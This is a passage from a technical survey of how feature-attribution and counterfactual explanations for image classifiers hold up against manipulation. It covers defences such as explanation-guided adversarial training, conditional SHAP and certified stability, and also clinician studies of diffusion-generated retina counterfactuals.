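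The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, trained with a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain measures of error. Lunk and colleagues also tested deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\varepsilon$ and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the absolute sum of the gradients and made them sparser, even at small values of $\varepsilon$ that hardly affected accuracy.

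Another test supports the proposed cause. When the attacks used in training are limited by the Euclidean length of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel, training penalises the gradient's Euclidean length, which doesn't favour zeros. Training with such attacks did not increase sparsity, and neither did a stronger penalty on large weights. The theory explains why the maps are sparse but does not predict whether they stay the same from one input to the next.

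In the two-pixel example, the sparser map is accurate because training has stopped the classifier from using the second pixel. The map does not show which pixels an ordinarily trained classifier would use.

### Penalising changes in the map

A more direct approach is to penalise the movement of the map during training. Jiefeng Chen and other researchers did this in 2019 with a method called IG-NORM, which adds a penalty on the difference between the Integrated Gradients maps of a training picture and an altered copy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group, apply the idea to Grad-CAM maps in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. One part of their training objective is

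$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\lambda\,\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\rVert_2.$$

The first term measures how much the class probabilities change between the picture $x$ and its attacked copy $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$, and the second measures how much the map $\Phi$ changes. The complete method increased training time by 16%.

The attack that creates $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is designed to raise the classification error, so training doesn't search for the input changes that alter the map most while keeping the label. An attacker like the one Ghorbani and colleagues describe would use those changes. A test of this defence against a knowledgeable attacker would therefore have to optimise the change in the map directly.

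Chen and colleagues point out that a map can be stable and still highlight the wrong region. They therefore add a term that rewards maps for matching a mask of the meaningful region. But Heo and colleagues used the same kind of term to falsify maps, so matching the mask doesn't prove that the network uses the region inside it. Chen and colleagues also check how removing or keeping the highlighted regions affects the prediction, which is better evidence of what the network uses.

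### Asking more realistic questions

LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because a dishonest model can recognise their unrealistic test inputs and answer them with a harmless classifier. One remedy is to ask only about inputs that could occur. For SHAP, this changes what it means for a feature to be absent. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the usual version keeps the features in a set $S$ and draws the others from reference data without regard to them. The conditional version averages only over inputs that are plausible given the known features:

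$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

If the known features include a long criminal history, this version no longer combines it with an impossibly young age. The harmless classifier then has few inputs to act on. But the method must estimate how every set of features depends on every other, which is hard when there are many features.

Realistic sampling can also make the explanation less faithful. Suppose a model's score equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and a second feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the score is 0.5 above average. The usual version of SHAP gives all 0.5 to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses. In the conditional version, knowing either feature reveals the score, so each gets 0.25. If $x_1$ is race and $x_2$ is an address that reveals it, the defence keeps the model's use of race from being hidden but assigns half the credit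 to the address.

The defence depends on how realistic the inputs the sampler generates are. An attacker who knows how the sampler works can train a new detector of unrealistic inputs on its output, so these inputs must be hard to distinguish from real data even for that detector.

### Proving how far a map can move

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against stronger ones. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change of a certain kind can alter the result.

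Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify whether an explanation remains sufficient when the classifier sees slightly more of the image. In their example, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph of a sea turtle were enough for the classifier to label it "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

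An older certificate covers every addition of up to a fixed number of patches, but it requires a smoothed classifier that averages its predictions over randomly masked copies of the image. If each patch stays visible with probability $\lambda$, the certificate can cover at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added patches. With $\lambda=0.25$, that is two patches out of 196, and such heavy masking lowers accuracy considerably.

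Jin and colleagues instead estimate the share of random additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To know this share to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to test

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

additions. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 queries are enough, and the method works on any classifier without changing it. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than gradient methods did. But the guarantee concerns random additions, so an attacker can still look for the rare ones that flip the label. An explanation that selected the whole picture would also pass perfectly, because nothing would be left to add. Jin and colleagues avoid this by always selecting a quarter of the features.

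Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the map itself. They first reduce it to a yes-or-no answer for each pixel, according to whether the pixel ranks in the top $K$ percent. They then add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture many times and see how often the answer for each pixel stays the same. If it is the same with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, it cannot change under any alteration whose Euclidean length is below

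$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Otherwise the method abstains for that pixel. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The probabilities are estimates from 100 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It applies to the smoothed yes-or-no map, not to the original one.

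Within this radius, the attacker's knowledge makes no difference. But the radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.10 is enough to change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step each. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed eight steps in every value, for a length of up to 12.2. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, but these required more noise and left more pixels without a certificate for most methods.

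Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. LRP and RISE gave the best combination of certified pixels, localisation and faithfulness. RISE masks the picture at random many times and averages the masks, weighted by the classifier's scores. Their method works with any attribution method but multiplies the computation by the number of noisy copies. RISE used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 copies require 600,000 queries per photograph.

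Plain gradients and Guided Backprop had some of the highest shares of certified pixels when Anani and colleagues computed them at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, but their maps were nearly the same grid for every picture. In a test with four photographs in a square, they did no better than chance at locating the one that showed the requested class. Deleting the highlighted pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the artificial pattern left by the deletion. A map that barely changes from picture to picture can therefore score well on both a certificate of stability and a deletion test.

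The certificate also does not check whether the network itself has been manipulated. The false maps of Heo and colleagues would probably be easy to certify, because they highlight the border regardless of what the picture shows.

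## Does a cleaned-up explanation still describe the original model?

A search that flips a prediction with an invisible change correctly shows that the classifier responds to that change. Smooth masks, generative models and robust classifiers all push the search towards changes that people can see. If the classifier relies on patterns that people can't see, the explanation may leave out those patterns and highlight something the classifier hardly uses.

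### Normal operation or everything that moves the decision

Fong and Vedaldi want explanations to describe a classifier in normal operation. They argue that what an explanation means depends on what the changes to the input mean. Deleting a region simulates a picture in which something hid that region, so we can learn about the region from how the classifier's output changes. A mask that triggers an artifact doesn't simulate any picture a camera would record. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier called a scan "diseased" would learn little from a speckle that no scanner produces.

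The opposing view is that an explanation should report what the model does, however absurd it looks. *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024) discusses an argument by Altmeyer and other researchers that methods that prioritize plausibility can return counterfactuals that look right but don't describe the model. If an invisible change to an image switches the classifier's output from "diseased" to "healthy", the classifier has a defect, and an explanation that instead shows the lesion removed makes the classifier look more sensible than it is.

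The two views are closer than they seem, because a model's normal operation can also involve patterns that people can't see. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs contain some of these patterns, so an account of normal operation should include them and leave out only the quirks that ordinary photographs never trigger. Realism and visibility are separate requirements, although many defences impose both.

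### A classifier that relies on a tag

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a face the score

$$s = m + 2t + 500q - 1.5$$

and predicts "smiling" if the score is positive. Here $m$ is 1 if the person smiles, $t$ is 1 if there is a small copyright tag in the corner, and $q$ is the strength of an invisible speckle that ordinary photographs don't contain. The classifier relies mainly on the tag because most smiling faces in its training data had one. The table shows what happens to an unsmiling face without a tag.

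| Change | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | Not smiling |
| Speckle of strength 0.004 | 0.5 | Smiling |
| Tag | 0.5 | Smiling |
| Smile | −0.5 | Not smiling |
| Smile and speckle of strength 0.002 | 0.5 | Smiling |

An unrestricted search returns the speckle because it is the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision. This result is accurate, but an auditor who saw only it would never learn about the tag. Something similar probably happened to DiME in Bender and colleagues' planted-tag experiment. Reporting whatever changes the decision is therefore a poor rule for a search that returns a single answer.

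If the search is limited to realistic photographs like those in the training data, adding the tag becomes the smallest change that alters the prediction, and it counts as the explanation on both views. But a generative model trained on faces without tags can't produce one. The search then has to change the mouth, and since a smile isn't enough, it succeeds only if the image also contains some speckle. The viewer sees a new smile and the prediction "smiling", and concludes that the classifier works as intended. This is more misleading than speckle alone, which nobody would mistake for a smile.

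A harder case is a tag that people can't see, such as a faint watermark that one hospital's scanner adds to every image. The watermark predicts the label in normal operation, but a classifier that relies on it may fail at a hospital with a different scanner. A defence that allows only visible changes would hide it. An auditor could find it by averaging the raw changes from many searches. The watermark is in the same place each time, so it remains in the average, while unrelated parts of the changes mostly cancel, shrinking to about a tenth of their size over 100 images. The auditor would then have to check that unaltered images also contain the pattern, since some adversarial patterns work on many images without occurring in any of them.

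### What a helper contributes

Many methods use a helper, an extra model that guides or restricts the search. DVCE has two helpers, a diffusion model and a robust classifier. It turns the robust classifier's gradient towards the gradient of the classifier under study. Farid and colleagues measured the angle between these two gradients while DVCE altered 100 images, and found that it exceeded 60° in about 97.7% of cases. Such large angles are unsurprising because each gradient has 196,608 entries, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are typically within about 0.1° of perpendicular.

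They then ran DVCE with the robust classifier but without the classifier it was supposed to explain. Comparing the pictures, they found that the classifier under study had only a limited effect on them, and concluded that DVCE's changes can't be attributed solely to that classifier. They showed example pictures but did not measure how much each model contributed.

The formula makes this result look odd at first. If the two unit gradients are perpendicular and the cone has a half-angle of 30°, the search moves in the direction

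$$\cos 30^\circ\, v + \sin 30^\circ\, w \approx 0.87\,v + 0.50\,w,$$

where $v$ is the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ is the robust classifier's. The classifier under study contributes the larger share. However, its gradient probably consists largely of fine speckle, which the diffusion model removes, while the robust gradient contains shapes that survive. Each small step can raise the score of the classifier under study even if the helper determines most of what a viewer sees.

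Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also warn that robust helpers can mislead viewers into crediting the changes to the wrong classifier. Their method uses an attribution map to choose a region and sets the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. They prove that the trimmed gradient is always less than 90° from the full one, so a small enough step along it still makes the new class more likely. But DVCE's steps have the same property, and it does not show where the visible content comes from.

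Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, raise the concern for counterfactual videos and extend it to text prompts. If a method gives an image generator the name of the target class, what the generator has learned about that class shapes the picture. This objection applies to Luu and colleagues' method, because its diffusion model receives a text description of the target class.

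Wang and colleagues use a video generator that continues a given first frame. They search for starting noise that makes it produce a clip resembling the original but labelled differently by the classifier under study. That classifier supplies the only information about the new class. One of their classifiers recognised facial emotions with 98.9% accuracy, which fell to zero under attack. The search still produced recognisable changes of expression, for example from neutral to fearful, so a robust helper model isn't always necessary. But the method still relies on the generator as a helper. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on videos of the same kind, and it can show only movements it has learned to produce.

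### Explaining only robust classifiers

Another proposal is to make the classifier robust, so that the search requires less guidance. In 2019, Santurkar and other researchers used a single robust classifier to synthesise images. According to Wang and colleagues, this line of work showed that attacks on robust classifiers change pictures in meaningful ways, and later researchers adapted such attacks to produce counterfactual explanations.

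Senthilkumar tested the idea quantitatively in a bachelor's thesis. He trained one ordinary network and three increasingly robust ones on handwritten digits. He then searched for counterfactuals without a separate generative model, favouring inputs that the network itself associated with the target class. He measured plausibility by the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real examples of that class. The robust networks gave more plausible digits than the ordinary one, and stronger robust training increased plausibility further. On tabular data about Californian housing, the robust networks did better only for counterfactuals near the decision boundary. All the networks were very small, with a single hidden layer.

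An attack on a robustly trained classifier doesn't always change the image in a meaningful way. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) applied four attacks to two of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. One attack's changes still looked like noise. Another always fooled the classifiers but sometimes made no meaningful change, as with a photograph of a slug. Their own attack, which favours changes to groups of neighbouring pixels, gave the most recognisable results. The researchers judged this by eye and show only two photographs, so it isn't clear how common the failures are, but the comparison does show that the restrictions on the search still matter with robust classifiers.

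A robust classifier can also ignore changes that people consider important. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, with no classifier involved, to make small changes that turned pictures into members of another class, producing 200,000 altered pictures from 10,000 training pictures. Ordinary classifiers mostly recognised the new class, while robust ones did very poorly and often kept the old label. Robust classifiers were also more likely to misclassify an original training picture if a small change could turn it into another class.

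Suppose a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 are a distance of 1 apart. If robust training requires the same label for every change of length up to 0.5, the picture halfway between them has to be labeled both 3 and 8. The classifier can't do both, so it may learn to ignore the strokes that distinguish the two pictures. It may ignore a faint copyright tag for the same reason. An explanation of the robust classifier would then omit a visible feature that the ordinary classifier uses. Yeats and colleagues tested one network design on two collections of small pictures, and they measured changes only by Euclidean length.

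Making a classifier robust usually reduces its accuracy. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, trained ordinary and robust classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ordinary classifier was 92.4% accurate and the robust one 90.0%. The gap was larger in balanced accuracy (80.7% and 74.4%), which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight. Bhusal and colleagues found a much greater loss on ten ImageNet classes.

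If a hospital uses the robust classifier, an explanation of that classifier describes the model that makes the decisions. If the hospital uses the ordinary classifier for its accuracy but explains a robust copy, the explanation describes a different model. The accuracies of the two retina classifiers imply that they disagree on at least 2.4% of the photographs. Even where they agree, they may reach the same answer in different ways.

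### What clinicians found

Ilanchezian and colleagues kept the ordinary classifier and combined its gradient with the robust classifier's, as DVCE does. They then tested the results on six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers. In each trial, participants saw three retina photographs for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They easily spotted counterfactuals from an older method that uses a robust classifier but no diffusion model, and the ophthalmologists were right about those 90.4% of the time. The older method sometimes made a diseased eye look "healthy" by drawing artificial blood vessels over the lesions.

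The method worked less well on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists identified the generated scans more often than chance for every diagnosis, and 66.7% of the time when the scan was supposed to look healthy. The diffusion model often filled holes in diseased tissue without restoring the normal thickness of the layers.

In a further test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly. Because the sample was small, the margin of error for counterfactuals extends down to about 64%. The researchers had also chosen only counterfactuals that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real photographs.

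These are good results for patient education and medical training, two uses that Ilanchezian and colleagues propose. They don't show what the classifier relies on, because nobody asked the ophthalmologists to predict its decisions. A program that ignored the classifier and drew realistic lesions could do just as well in both tests. Ilanchezian and colleagues also suggest using counterfactuals to check whether a classifier relies on hospital or device logos. In that check, convincing lesions could reassure people even if the classifier doesn't rely on them.

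When Ilanchezian and colleagues compared helpers, the ordinary classifier's gradient alone added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy eyes. The robust gradient alone produced clear lesions, and the combined gradient produced lesions that were almost as good. They saw combining the gradients as a way to get clear pictures while keeping the more accurate classifier. But we would also expect these results if the robust helper supplied most of the visible lesions, as Farid and colleagues concluded about DVCE.

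The diffusion model also affected the counterfactuals. It removed lesions from diseased eyes even when only the ordinary classifier guided it. Adding 2,631 mostly diseased photographs to its training data improved the disease counterfactuals, although the classifiers weren't trained on them. Some signs of advanced disease, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, still never appeared. The researchers suspect that the classifiers didn't use these signs, but the diffusion model may have been trained on too few examples to draw them.

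People without medical training also respond well to such pictures. In *GANterfactual* (2022), participants saw explanations of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Counterfactual X-rays helped them understand the classifier better than LIME or LRP maps did, and also increased their trust in it. The X-rays were generated by a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures of one kind into another. A standard CycleGAN did very poorly at changing the classifier's decision, evidently because learning to imitate X-rays of the other class did not teach it enough about what affects that decision. It succeeded only after the researchers added a training term that rewarded changing the decision.

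### Separating the classifier from its helpers

Farid and colleagues tested DVCE by running the search again without the classifier under study and comparing the pictures. The same control would work for many methods. If the pictures hardly change, they provide little information about that classifier. Another control is to substitute a different classifier and keep everything else the same. Heshmati and colleagues found that, with the same target label "snail", their attack made different changes for their two robust networks, as one would expect if the changes depend on the classifier.

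Repeating the search with another helper tests whether a change comes from the helper. A change that appears with several independently trained helpers is less likely to come from any one of them, though helpers with similar training data may share a blind spot, such as never having seen the tag. Farid and colleagues ran their method, LDCE, on the same ImageNet classifier with two diffusion models, one trained on ImageNet and one trained on other images with captions. The flip rates were nearly equal, but two methods can flip equally many decisions through different changes, so testing whether the explanation is stable would require comparing the changes picture by picture. Farid and colleagues also recommend several random starting points for each picture, because the added noise affects which features appear.

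LDCE also limits the diffusion model's influence by using what it has learned about the target class only to filter the classifier's gradient. This rules out one way for the diffusion model to add features that don't come from the classifier, but it still redraws the picture. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that social biases in the diffusion model could make the explanations misleading.

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, build the classifier on top of the helper, a diffusion model with an encoder that summarises a tissue image in 512 numbers. The classifier works from those numbers. To make a counterfactual, they shift the numbers in the direction that favours the new class and use the diffusion model to generate an image from the result. The classifier can use only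 information that the encoder passes on, which narrows the gap between what the classifier uses and what the helper can generate. This doesn't help when a hospital already uses a classifier that works directly from pixels.

They also separated changes in staining, which can vary between laboratories, from changes in the tissue itself. For a genetic marker of bowel cancer, changes in the tissue accounted for most of the shift in the predictions. They used independent classifiers to confirm the general trends. This agreement is useful evidence, but disagreement would be ambiguous, because if the original classifier relies on a tag and the independent ones learned from images without it, they will reject a counterfactual that correctly shows the tag.

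Researchers can test a suspected feature on new photographs without a helper, as Farid and colleagues did with young bald eagles. In the tag example, one could photograph unsmiling people, add the tag to half the pictures, and compare the predictions. A photograph of a smiling person without a tag would show that the counterfactual is misleading, because the classifier would still predict "not smiling".
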